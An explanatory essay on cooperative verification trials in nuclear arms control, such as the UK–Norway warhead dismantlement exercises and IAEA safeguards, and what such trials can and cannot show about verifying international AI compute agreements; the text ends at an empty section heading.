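# Cooperative verification trials and their limits as evidence

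## What cooperative verification trials are and what they are for

A cooperative verification trial is a practice run, demonstration or pilot of an inspection system, which the inspected side agrees to host and helps arrange. In one trial, part of the UK–Norway Initiative, inspectors from one country followed a mock nuclear warhead through a facility in the other. No treaty required the visit. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, writes that the project focused on how inspectors from states with and without nuclear weapons could help monitor the disassembly of a real warhead.

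Verification means gathering evidence about whether a party keeps an agreement, and judging compliance from that evidence. Arms control specialists sometimes separate the two steps. Ifft notes that "monitoring" generally refers to collecting the information and "verification" to the judgement, which governments make at the political level. The host is the party whose site, equipment or activity is inspected, and the inspector checks the host's claims. Writing on artificial intelligence (AI) often calls the host the "Prover" and the inspector the "Verifier", as *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, does. Under many agreements each state is both host and inspector. States can also check on each other without a host, by satellite or through intelligence work, but those unilateral methods fall outside the subject because they need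 no rehearsal with the other side.

An inspecting state wants verification to provide assurance, meaning justified confidence that the system would detect a violation in real use. Assurance comes in degrees, and no instrument can determine how much is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. As Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*, both numbers were political judgements about how much remaining uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that needed intrusive checking. A trial can show how much uncertainty a procedure leaves, but governments still have to decide whether to accept it.

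### Kinds of trial

Cooperative verification trials have no standard classification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, keeps a reading list, *Arms Control Agreements, Demonstrations & Experiments*, whose titles show some of the variety. Trials differ mainly in how much of a real inspection they reproduce.

In a technology demonstration, people show that a piece of equipment works in front of an audience, often from the other side. One example is Los Alamos National Laboratory's Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration, which the laboratory reported on in 2001. In a joint experiment, scientists from both sides take measurements together, as they did in the Black Sea Experiment, a Soviet-American measurement of a warhead aboard a ship.

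A mock inspection adds people and rules. Inspectors arrive, escorts meet them, and the host turns down some of their requests. Someone must then write a report that both sides will sign. Some of this can be rehearsed around a table. In 1999 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory published lessons from the first joint US–Russian tabletop exercise, which prepared both countries for on-site inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

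A field exercise carries out an inspection at a real or realistic site, with the transport, equipment and delays that involves. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reported in 1969 on Cloud Gap, which tested the monitored destruction of nuclear weapons in this way. A pilot goes further in one respect, by running the monitoring equipment at a working site, alongside machinery in normal use, for long enough to show whether the two can operate together.

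The labels are loose in practice. Developers of AI verification call most of their current projects pilots, although one of them, the recomputation system that the engineering firm Amodo is building, runs on a single rack of chips and so sits closer to a technology demonstration. (Recomputation means rerunning a sample of recorded AI work to check that it matches what the host declared.)

Cooperative verification trials are similar to the one-time "exhibitions" of new or modified weapons that each side held for the other under the strategic arms treaties START I and New START. Four had taken place under New START by early 2014, including exhibitions of Russia's RS-24 missile and an American bomber converted to other uses. Ifft observes that an exhibition may involve more information or access than a regular inspection would. The host of a trial may also provide more than it would in a regular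 inspection, so the trial's results may not fully apply to regular inspections.

### Five purposes

States and companies hold trials for at least five reasons, and a single event often serves several of them.

One purpose is to show that a method works at all. For warheads, the question is whether an instrument can confirm that an object is a warhead without revealing its design. One proposed solution is the information barrier, a set of equipment and procedures that measures something secret but releases only an agreed answer. In the version Ifft describes, a closed box takes the radiation measurements, stores nothing and shows a green or a red light. The first working example of such a box is significant evidence that the method can work.

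Another purpose is to rehearse procedures. An inspection agreement has to fix the size of the team, the areas open to it, the equipment it may bring, the form of its reports and the handling of disputes. START I had 124 definitions. Drafters cannot foresee every problem with a text that detailed, and a rehearsal reveals problems while they are still easy to fix. Training people is a separate purpose of rehearsals. Escorts, inspectors and interpreters have to learn work that few of them have done before, and even a well-designed procedure can fail if the team has never used it.

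Trials can also serve to build trust. Ifft recommends that the United States and Russia exchange visits to the sites where they make, store and dismantle warheads, both to build confidence and to let the two sides discuss possible procedures in realistic settings. He adds that experience with START and the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty showed the value of such activities. It is reasonable to pursue both aims together, but people who report on a visit may describe it as a success on either ground, and a reader has to work out which one they mean.

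The remaining purpose is to measure how well the system catches violations. Unlike the others, it requires violations to test the system on. The two measures are the detection probability, which is the chance that a violation raises an alarm, and the false alarm rate, which is the chance that the system flags a host who has kept the rules. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a box whose light is always red would catch every fake warhead, but it would be useless because it would also flag every real one.

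Suppose inspectors carry out ten mock inspections, and each ends with a green light and a signed report. The equipment and procedures have worked, the teams have practiced, and the two sides probably think better of each other. The lack of false alarms also provides some evidence about the false-alarm rate. But if all ten objects were exactly what the host declared, there was no cheating to detect, so the results are consistent with any detection probability from zero to one.

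The main mistake people make about cooperative trials is therefore to take a working instrument, a smooth rehearsal, a trained team or a warmer relationship as evidence that the system would catch a violation. This is easy to do in good faith, because these are all real achievements and a system without them would hardly catch anyone.

### What AI verification would check

Developers train an AI model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. Running the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. Both happen in data centres, on clusters of specialised chips, and the amount of calculation involved is called compute. Most proposals for international rules start with the chips. Harack and colleagues point out that chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to place verifiable controls on than data or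 algorithms.

Under such an agreement the host would declare what its chips had been doing and the inspector would check the declaration. Three examples show the sort of claim involved:

- a particular cluster ran only inference, and no training;
- the model loaded on a cluster is a specific, named model that has passed agreed safety tests;
- the total compute that went into training a model stayed under an agreed limit.

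The first two come from Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, which also includes a claim about training on agreed code and data. The third is common in the policy literature. Daley bases his analysis on a version in which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and accept monitoring of it.

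*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes how an inspector might test such claims on installations of thousands of chips running for months. Devices called network taps could copy the traffic between chips, and analysts could look for anything that did not fit the declared work. Sensors could record the cluster's power use. To check the claim about a named model, the inspector could use recomputation, which means rerunning some recorded requests through that model. Different answers could mean that the host was running something else, although small differences can arise innocently because the same model does not always produce identical results. To check the compute limit, the inspector could compare the work the host declares with the amount suggested by the chips and the power readings.

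All of this concerns chips that the inspector knows about. Baker and colleagues treat undeclared activity as a separate half of the problem, which includes both unexplained use of known data centres and data centres that a state has hidden. Coverage is the share of possible violations that would take place where the verification system can observe them. Nuclear and biological history gives reason to take coverage seriously, since it includes two cases in which a better instrument at a declared site would have made no difference. Ifft recalls that the International Atomic Energy Agency learned of Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment from a dissident group, and that the Soviet Union's illegal anthrax production was exposed by a leak that killed people nearby.

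A rule can also fail to achieve its purpose even if everyone obeys it. As training methods become more efficient, a run under the compute limit may produce a model that the limit was meant to prevent. Daley rightly treats this as a separate problem from hidden clusters, since better detection would not solve it. Baker and colleagues similarly leave the choice of effective rules to separate work. At best, a trial of a compute-counting system would show that the system counts compute, without testing whether the limit achieves its purpose.

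Harack and colleagues judge that compliance with rules on data centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, but they warn that a determined state could probably get round the chip-based and sensor-based methods until research advances substantially. They list pilot programmes and red teaming (assigning people to defeat a system in order to test it) among the things that would advance this research. They list the two separately, and a pilot can easily go ahead without a red team.

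### Why pilots are in demand in 2026

Two events in 2026 made these research plans more urgent. The first was a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July. Its web page came to list 1,171 signatories, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gave a slightly higher count a day later. The signatories warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools for a coordinated slowdown. They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to control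 the speed of automated AI research.

The statement does not use the word "verification", but Amodo explicitly linked the statement to it. The link is direct, since a shared slowdown is hard to sustain if nobody can tell who is keeping to it. Amodo also has an interest in making the link because it builds verification equipment.

The second event was a diplomatic agreement between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, announced by the White House in late September, to create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The two sides also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement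 did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to create some common safety mechanisms (TVN24, *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*), and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. The agreement on military decisions does not appear in any written statement from the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance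 with it (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

So people are calling for pilots before there is any agreement for them to serve. Some think this is the right order. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, expects a deadly AI accident to push Presidents Trump and Xi into an emergency deal. He argues in Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to confirm a Chinese halt does not exist today. This is one person's forecast, but even if a deal comes about less dramatically, untested equipment will be of little use to negotiators in a hurry.

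Others doubt that so much depends on verifying what China does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not closely follow American work. On that reasoning, a US slowdown would slow China too, so the United States might not need an agreement in order to regulate, though limits on inputs such as compute would still reduce its lead. If this is right, verification between the two countries is less urgent than the letter's supporters tend to assume, though it would still matter for any limit that both were meant to keep.

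Daley argues more generally for starting joint testing early, to establish a shared technical baseline before treaty positions harden. His precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later built into the verification system of the nuclear test ban. He concedes that the precedent is imperfect, since the group worked inside an existing arms control system and AI does not allow twenty years of preparation. He instead proposes short cycles, perhaps beginning with parallel national or unofficial exercises, to test what candidate systems can detect, what information they leak and how quickly they give warning.

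## What a successful trial does and does not prove

A trial in which the host follows every rule can show what an inspection costs, whether people can carry out the procedures at a working site, and how often the system raises a false alarm. It does not show how likely the system is to detect a violation.

The false alarm rate is worth knowing. If a system wrongly flags a compliant host in 5% of inspections, and the agreement allows twenty inspections a year, the host can expect about one false accusation a year. Few governments would accept that for long, and inspectors who see a false alarm every year may start to dismiss real ones. In AI verification, small innocent differences between original and recomputed results could cause such alarms. A pilot on a compliant cluster is a good way to find out how much difference the inspector should tolerate.

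However, a wider tolerance gives a host more room to cheat, and that pilot cannot show how much. Engineers who tune a system only on compliant runs can't measure how many violations it would miss, only how many false alarms they remove, so the easiest way to improve their results is to raise the threshold until the alarm never goes off.

### What a clean report is worth

An inspecting government wants to know how likely the host is to be cheating, given that an inspection found nothing. It can work this out with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let p be the chance of a violation that the government assumed beforehand (the prior), d the detection probability and f the false alarm rate. Then:

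chance of a violation after a clean report = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the chance that the host cheats and escapes detection. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the host complies and correctly receives a clean report.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 hosts are cheating, so the prior probability that a given host is cheating is 20%. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the system clears 760 of the 800 compliant hosts. If its detection probability is 90%, it also clears 20 cheats, so 20 of the 780 cleared hosts, or about 2.6%, are cheating. If its detection probability is only 20%, it clears 160 cheats, so 160 of the 920 cleared hosts, or about 17%, are cheating. A clean report in the second case barely reduces the government's suspicion from the original 20%.

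A trial without violations cannot distinguish these two systems. The probability that a compliant host receives ten clean reports in a row is (1 − f)¹⁰, or about 60% here. This probability does not depend on d, so adding more runs of this kind will not produce evidence for one system over the other.

Repeated inspections under a real agreement can help more. With the weaker system, five clean reports in a row would lower the chance of a violation to about 10%, if each inspection had an independent 20% chance of catching cheating. But a host with a reliable way to fool the equipment would pass all five inspections as easily as one.

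The 20% prior is an assumption, and a trial cannot supply it. Medical studies can have the same limit. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a teaching text, explains that a study that recruits sick and healthy people separately provides no information about how likely a patient was to have the disease before the test. Organisers who stage violations likewise decide how many there will be. A government must base its prior on other evidence, such as intelligence reports and the host's history and incentives. A more suspicious government, starting at 50%, would end at about 10% after a clean report from the better system and about 46% after one from the weaker system.

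The prior probability of cheating may also depend on the verification system itself. A host that expects inspectors to catch it is less likely to cheat, and governments design verification partly for this effect. But deterrence depends on what the host believes about the probability of detection, which gives the inspecting side another reason to find out the actual probability.

### Violations outside the inspected sites

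The 90% in this example applies only to violations the system can observe. If half of all violations occur outside declared sites, the system catches 90% of the other half, or 45% overall. A clean report then lowers suspicion to about 13% instead of 2.6%. (This leaves out the small chance that a false alarm at a declared site coincides with cheating elsewhere.) The table applies the same prior and false alarm rate to several combinations.

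| Detection probability at declared sites | Share of violations at declared sites | Overall detection probability | Chance of a violation after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | all | 90% | 2.6% |
| 20% | all | 20% | 17% |
| 90% | half | 45% | 13% |
| 100% | half | 50% | 12% |
| 90% | four fifths | 72% | 7% |

When coverage is only half, replacing the imperfect instrument with a perfect one at the declared sites improves the result by about one percentage point. Keeping the imperfect instrument and raising coverage to four fifths improves it much more. A trial at a site the host has declared can help improve the instrument, but it provides no estimate of coverage.

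The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while inspections were going on, and governments greatly strengthened the system as a result. Inspectors now rely partly on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites. A trial at a declared plant would not test whether those tips arrive.

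Coverage can be partial, because a violation can pass through several places and inspectors may see only some of them. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives an example in which a state removes spent fuel from its declared stock, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant, and turns the plutonium into metal at a hidden site. Inspectors have two chances to notice before the material reaches the hidden site. They might have a similar chance to detect a hidden AI data centre if its chips came from declared stock. To estimate coverage, analysts therefore have to trace whole routes to a violation and work out which steps inspectors could see.

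### How much a small trial can establish

Small samples limit what a trial can show even about the quantities it measures. If 30 inspections of compliant hosts produce no alarm, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%. At that rate, 30 inspections in a row would produce no alarm about one time in twenty, which is the conventional cutoff for ruling a rate out. This highest remaining rate is called the 95% upper bound. With ten clean inspections the bound is about 26%, and lowering it to 1% would take about 300. Dividing three by the number of clean inspections gives a quick approximation.

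The same reasoning applies to detection if the organisers stage violations, as they did in Field Test 34 of the American Cloud Gap programme. If inspectors catch all 20 of 20 staged violations, the 95% lower confidence bound on the detection probability is about 86%. If they miss one, the bound falls to about 78%.

These bounds assume that the runs are independent and resemble real inspections. Thirty runs by one team on one rack of chips may provide far less evidence than thirty independent runs, because any feature of the team or the rack that happens to help affects every run.

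The 86% figure also applies only to the kinds of violation that the organisers staged. The IAEA's glossary lists several ways a state could conceal a diversion of nuclear material, including falsifying records, tampering with seals and cameras, replacing missing fuel assemblies with dummies, and borrowing material from another facility while inspectors are present. Twenty successful tests with dummy assemblies would set no bound on the chance of detecting borrowed material.

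An average across methods can also mislead. If a system catches three methods of cheating 95% of the time and a fourth only 20% of the time, its average detection probability is about 76%. But a host that knows about the weakness will use the fourth method, so the inspecting side should plan on 20%.

Real treaties also offer few cases from which to estimate detection probability. Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems in wide use have had no known major failures and have detected every known attempt at a serious violation. This is encouraging, but he counts at most a few such attempts. If there were three and the systems caught all three, the 95% lower bound on their detection probability would be only about 37%. The record would also omit any violation that nobody has discovered.

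### Volunteers and easy cases

Researchers in other fields have measured how much results change when the first people or places to take part are unusually favourable. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied a programme in which the American company Opower sent households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. The programme included 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. Because letters were assigned at random, each trial gave a reliable estimate of the effect at its own site.

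Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites, with about 508,000 households, to predict the average saving at the next 101. Although he adjusted for measured differences between the households, his predictions were 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points too high, depending on the method. The true average was 1.26% of electricity use, so the predictions overstated the saving by roughly a third to a half.

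This result required no manipulation. Electricity companies in environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly to it. Companies also tended to start with heavy users, who had more electricity to save. An even earlier academic test, on about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb, had found effects three to six times as large as those at Opower's first ten sites.

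Allcott also describes a similar case in surgery. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation for hardening of an artery in the neck. Only experienced surgeons and institutions with low previous death rates could take part. The trials found the operation relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. But death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and drugs might have been better for some patients.

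Evaluations of medical tests come closer to verification, because a medical test also has a detection probability and a false alarm rate. Researchers often combine the two in a diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in a sick person divided by the odds in a healthy one. Across 218 evaluations, those that compared people already known to be ill with a separate healthy group produced odds ratios about three times as high as those that used ordinary clinical patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). Studies with separate healthy groups tend to include people whose illness or health is more obvious than doctors find in practice, a problem called spectrum bias.

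A verification trial that reports a detection probability of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% has an odds ratio of 171. If the true ratio were smaller by a factor of three and the false alarm rate stayed the same, the true detection probability would be 75%. The factor of three is itself uncertain. A later set of 487 evaluations gave a value of 4.9 for studies that compared severe cases with healthy people, but only five evaluations had that design, and the margin of error ran from 0.6 to 37.

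Blinding matters as well. In the 218 evaluations, odds ratios were about 30% higher when the people who established the true diagnosis already knew the test result. The equivalent in a verification trial would be a referee who sees the inspectors' report before deciding whether a violation took place.

These comparisons give good reason to expect that a trial with a volunteer host and obvious violations will overstate performance, but they cannot show by how much. A state that intends to cheat can study the verification method and change its behaviour to defeat it. Electricity customers do not study the letters for ways to make the programme fail, and diseases do not deliberately evade a new test, so the gap between trial and real use could be far larger in verification than in medicine or energy saving.

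Selection can also make a trial understate how well a method would work elsewhere. Allcott points out that an organisation willing to try new programmes may already have many good ones, so that another adds little. In verification, a first trial may involve prototype equipment and inexperienced inspectors, and both could improve. His results still support running careful trials, because randomised results from other sites predicted a site's savings better than weaker methods applied at the site itself. They also support choosing sites at random, or at least choosing varied ones, instead of relying on volunteers.

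### Goals to test against

Trial organisers also need a standard for judging their results, and specialists in warhead verification do not share one. Bonin, Uribe and colleagues (2020), in *Facilitating International Cooperation through a Metrics Framework for Comparative Assessment*, complain that their field has no equivalent of "miles per gallon" for cars. All of them worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US nuclear weapons programme.

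Two information barriers are hard to compare because nobody has agreed how to measure the secret information each one leaks, or how much leakage is acceptable. It is also unclear how much a better barrier would increase the inspector's confidence, given all the other evidence. International projects, including the UK–Norway Initiative, have produced a series of proposals and demonstrations, but outsiders still have difficulty judging whether a new proposal is better than an older one. Without agreed measures, a team can truthfully report that its demonstration succeeded, but negotiators cannot compare it with anything else.

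Bonin and colleagues suggest that this partly results from how earlier treaties worked. American and Russian negotiators counted missiles and bombers as a proxy for deployed warheads, so inspectors could mostly use existing monitoring technology. Scientists supplied solutions as negotiators needed them, and nobody had to decide how well a method should confirm that an individual object was a warhead.

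In 2016, four American national laboratories described how to evaluate monitoring under a hypothetical agreement to reduce nuclear stockpiles. Their measures included the time needed to detect a discrepancy, the time needed to become confident about its size, and the rates of false positives and false negatives. Bonin and colleagues want countries to develop such measures together, starting with an agreed set of scenarios and objectives, because a method may perform well for one purpose and badly for another.

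The IAEA's safeguards, which monitor civilian nuclear material, are further ahead. They define how much material matters, using a "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms for plutonium, roughly the amount from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA also sets performance targets, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period.

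The history of these numbers is useful for anyone designing standards for AI because it shows that provisional figures were enough to get started. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts how a group of technical advisers spent several years trying to quantify the IAEA's objective. In 1977 they proposed values for the significant quantity, detection time, detection probability and false alarm probability as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluation, and the agency accepted them on that basis.

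Some of the goals look modest. In one example from the IAEA's glossary, an inspection of fresh reactor fuel aims for a 50% chance of detecting gross defects. Even so, inspectors can plan around a stated figure and critics can challenge it, as Cochran does at length. He argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller. He also objects that the agency allows a month to detect the diversion of plutonium metal, although it estimates that a state could turn the metal into weapon components in seven to ten days.

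Reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent fuel, show why the size of the violation matters. A small plant might handle 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 800 kilograms of plutonium. If its accounts are uncertain by 0.5% to 1%, then 4 to 8 kilograms, between half and all of a significant quantity, could go missing within the normal error. Even if a trial at such a plant showed that the instruments work exactly as designed, a state could still divert enough plutonium to matter.

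The safeguards figures are calculated detection probabilities, not observed success rates. Analysts derive them from assumptions about how a state would divert material and how accurately inspectors can measure it. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* describes a computer model for testing how sensitive the results are to some of those assumptions. A trial with staged violations could provide a further check on such calculations.

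### Political judgement and other sources

Officials experienced in arms control might reply that no single rate decides whether a state is complying. Woolf (2011) supports this view in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress. Like Ifft, she regards the final judgement as essentially political. Information is almost always somewhat ambiguous, and treaty language can be unclear. Leaders have to decide whether an ambiguous activity is significant and whether it creates an unacceptable risk. They draw on satellites and other intelligence as well as inspections.

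This accurately describes how governments decide, and it is a good reason not to reject a system because one part has a low detection probability. The IAEA similarly evaluates all the relevant information it has and exercises judgement before it concludes that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The agency also sets detection targets for its own activities, which is consistent with this approach because people who combine several sources need to know how much weight each one deserves.

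Suppose a government adds an intelligence source that is independent of the inspectors, with a 50% chance of revealing a violation and a 5% false alarm rate. If neither the inspectors nor this source finds anything, a prior of 20% again falls to about 1.4% when the inspection system has a 90% chance of detecting a violation, but only to about 10% when it has a 20% chance. The extra source helps in both cases, but the remaining chance of a violation is still about seven times higher with the weaker inspections.

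A government might accept a 10% chance of a violation, particularly if the violation would be small. Woolf explains that the United States has considered a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it is confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. That standard is political, but a trial can test two parts of it. Organisers can stage a militarily significant violation and record whether the inspectors find it in time for a government to respond.

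## How a willing host makes the test easier

In a cooperative trial, the host's help removes difficulties that inspectors would face under a real agreement, including some that make violations hard to catch.

### What cooperation removes

The host usually chooses the site, the date and the activity. It can pick a building that is easy to inspect and spend months preparing it, so the inspectors do not have to work out which buildings matter or deal with one where things are easy to hide. Organisers also tend to start with a manageable task. Hoibraten (2011), in *The UK/Norway/VERTIC collaboration*, recalls that the UK–Norway team began with the dismantlement of one warhead out of many because they considered it the "easiest".

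Both sides then agree on a script. If they disagree during the trial about what the treaty allows, which could stall a real inspection, they can step out of character and settle the matter. American and British teams did this in 2008 at Burghfield, a British nuclear weapons plant, according to a US National Nuclear Security Administration report (2017) on 15 years of joint work with Britain.

The host often supplies the equipment, or both sides treat it as already cleared. In a real inspection, the inspectors would need to authenticate the equipment, which means checking that it is genuine and unaltered, and the host would need to certify that it is safe and collects no secrets. Either check can take a long time or fail, but a trial can assume that both have succeeded. At Burghfield in 2008, a physicist from an American weapons laboratory did by hand what an information barrier would have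 done. Britain and the United States can work this way because a 1958 agreement lets them exchange nuclear weapons secrets, but rival states would need an actual information barrier.

Trials usually use a surrogate instead of the real object. This protects design secrets, but it also spares inspectors from having to establish what the surrogate is, because the organisers built it. Under a real agreement, inspectors would face a sealed container and the host's claim that it holds a warhead. Specialists call the task of confirming that claim the initialisation problem.

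A cooperative host also answers questions, so inspectors don't have to interpret silence or evasion. In a 2002 exercise at Burghfield, plant staff talked, within limits, to the American visitors, which helped build confidence. At the American Pantex plant in 2006, the hosts gave scripted answers to avoid revealing secrets by accident, and the British visitors at first wondered whether the people they were talking to really worked there.

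Most importantly, the host in a trial has no motive to cheat or obstruct. A real host that wanted to obstruct would have respectable excuses. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) points out that a cynical host could use health and safety rules to keep inspectors away from sensitive areas. In a trial without staged violations, everyone knows that a broken seal or a missing record is almost certainly an accident, so the inspectors have less reason to pursue it.

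Inspectors, like their hosts, usually want the trial to succeed. At a London workshop in December 2011, delegates from 12 states without nuclear weapons noted that failure would reflect badly on the whole process, according to *The UK - Norway Initiative*, the initiative's report on the meeting. They found the British and Norwegian scenario realistic, but warned that a real inspection system might be more hostile.

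### Torland and Luvania

The exercises took place in Norway in December 2008 and June 2009. In the scenario, the Kingdom of Torland had ten "Odin" nuclear bombs left and invited inspectors from the Republic of Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons, to verify the dismantlement of one.

Norway played nuclear-armed Torland and Britain played non-nuclear Luvania, so each country took the other's real position. This let them see the problem from the other side. It also reduced the risk of breaching the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear-armed states to help others acquire the weapons, because a Norwegian site contained no warhead secrets to reveal. For the same reason, the mock bomb held radioactive cobalt-60 instead of plutonium.

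The planners invented histories, economies and security concerns for both countries but never drafted the treaty. The UK-Norway Initiative's 2009 slides listed a "mutual will to succeed" among the exercise's assumptions. Torland's stated objective was to show that it was complying with the treaty while protecting its secrets. It therefore had a reason to limit what the inspectors saw, but no reason to deceive them about the bomb. Cliff and colleagues, who worked for VERTIC, the project's independent observer, confirm that nobody practised evasion and add that the exercises were not about winning or losing.

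On the first visit, the inspectors toured the site and negotiated what they could do later. The British asked to measure the bomb outside its container, arguing that this would help show that the reading came from the bomb and not something else in the box. The Norwegians suspected a ploy and refused. The British admitted that they had partly wanted more time to look at the weapon's shape.

During the second visit, Torland dismantled the bomb over several days, out of the inspectors' sight. The inspectors first checked the room for hidden radioactive material and sealed possible exits. After each stage, they examined the closed containers that came out. According to the two governments' report on the exercise, *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative* (2010), Torland supplied all the equipment used inside the dismantlement building, and its staff took the measurements and applied the seals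 while the inspectors watched. The players treated the equipment as authenticated, but nobody carried out the checks.

The inspectors did have one safeguard of their own. They added glitter in glue to each seal, which made a random pattern that the host could not easily copy. Then, in an office outside the secure area, they used their own software to compare photographs of the patterns.

The information barrier that the two countries built together gave a positive result all four times the inspectors used it. In their report, the inspectors praised Torland's "exemplary" cooperation and confirmed "with a high degree of confidence" that the objects declared as the Odin weapon had moved through the declared process.

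The positive results meant only that each container held the expected type of radioactive material. None of the measures could confirm that the object was an Odin bomb. If Torland had put a convincing fake in the first container, the inspectors could have tracked the fake perfectly through every room and reached the same conclusion.

The tracking also had gaps. Some seals peeled off painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly. Covers over the dismantlement tools could have hidden a shielded container for removing material. Inspectors sometimes outnumbered the host's staff, so some could have taken measurements unsupervised, which was a risk for the host.

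Participants identified several moments when Torland could have removed material or fooled an instrument. The organisers questioned whether a host would take such a risk, since it could not have predicted these chances and probably would not get them again. Their doubt is reasonable for a single visit, but Torland had nine more bombs to dismantle, and a real host would control the building and could rehearse there. The organisers acknowledged when discussing the seals that a host with a state's resources could exploit any vulnerability given enough time.

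Relations grew friendlier as the week went on. The inspectors became more aware that the international community would examine their conclusions, which increased the pressure on them to deliver what the two sides had agreed. At the end, both teams were highly confident that they had met their obligations, despite what the organisers called "obvious weaknesses" in the verification methods and the host's security.

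### A less helpful host

The organisers knew they had made the security part of the test too easy. The Norwegian buildings were not high-security sites, and *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative* (2012), the Initiative's slides for a treaty meeting in Vienna, acknowledges that security "was only played lightly". In December 2010 the organisers therefore moved the scenario to a low-security building on a site belonging to Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, and added the guards, searches and barriers of a weapons plant.

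Britain now played Torland, and Norwegians played the inspectors. The inspectors had experience of chemical weapons inspections, nuclear safeguards or hosting the earlier exercises. The planners told the British hosts to put security first, act as if they had little experience of inspections, and respond to requests without volunteering help. The planners expected more confrontation and accepted that the inspectors might leave dissatisfied.

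In its account of this exercise, *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative*, a paper on further research into managed access, shows how much a host can withhold without breaking any rules. The inspectors expected a full briefing and building plans that would help them find routes for smuggling material out. Torland refused to release plans, allow location readings or discuss transport. It limited each visit to 75 minutes and four inspectors, citing explosives and radiation safety, but also because short visits by small groups are easier to control.

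The inspectors thought "facility" meant the room containing the bomb's container, while the hosts meant the whole building, so the time the inspectors spent changing into protective clothing came out of their 75 minutes. Only one inspector could approach the container. The teams had chosen seals at random to guard against tampering, but both sides at times lost sight of the seals before the hosts applied them.

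The Norwegians completed the formal objectives of the visit but had low confidence in what they had learned. They could not identify possible routes for diverting material and did not understand how the work in the building fitted into the rest of the dismantlement process. They also found the safety rules more intrusive than expected. The review concluded that inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons would struggle in such an unfamiliar place and would probably need several preparatory visits.

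The host did not cheat in either exercise, but inspectors reported high confidence in 2009 and low confidence in 2010. Part of the difference was justified, because the 2010 inspectors had less information. But the 2009 inspectors had no proof that the object was a bomb, and they had used unauthenticated equipment.

The comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from the host's manner, because the planners also changed the inspecting country, the site and the task. One task was a two-day preparatory visit and review, and the other was following a bomb through dismantlement. The organisers concluded that a cooperative atmosphere and a proactive host could increase confidence in verification. That is probably true, but a host that was hiding something would also have good reason to be friendly and proactive.

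### Who checks the equipment

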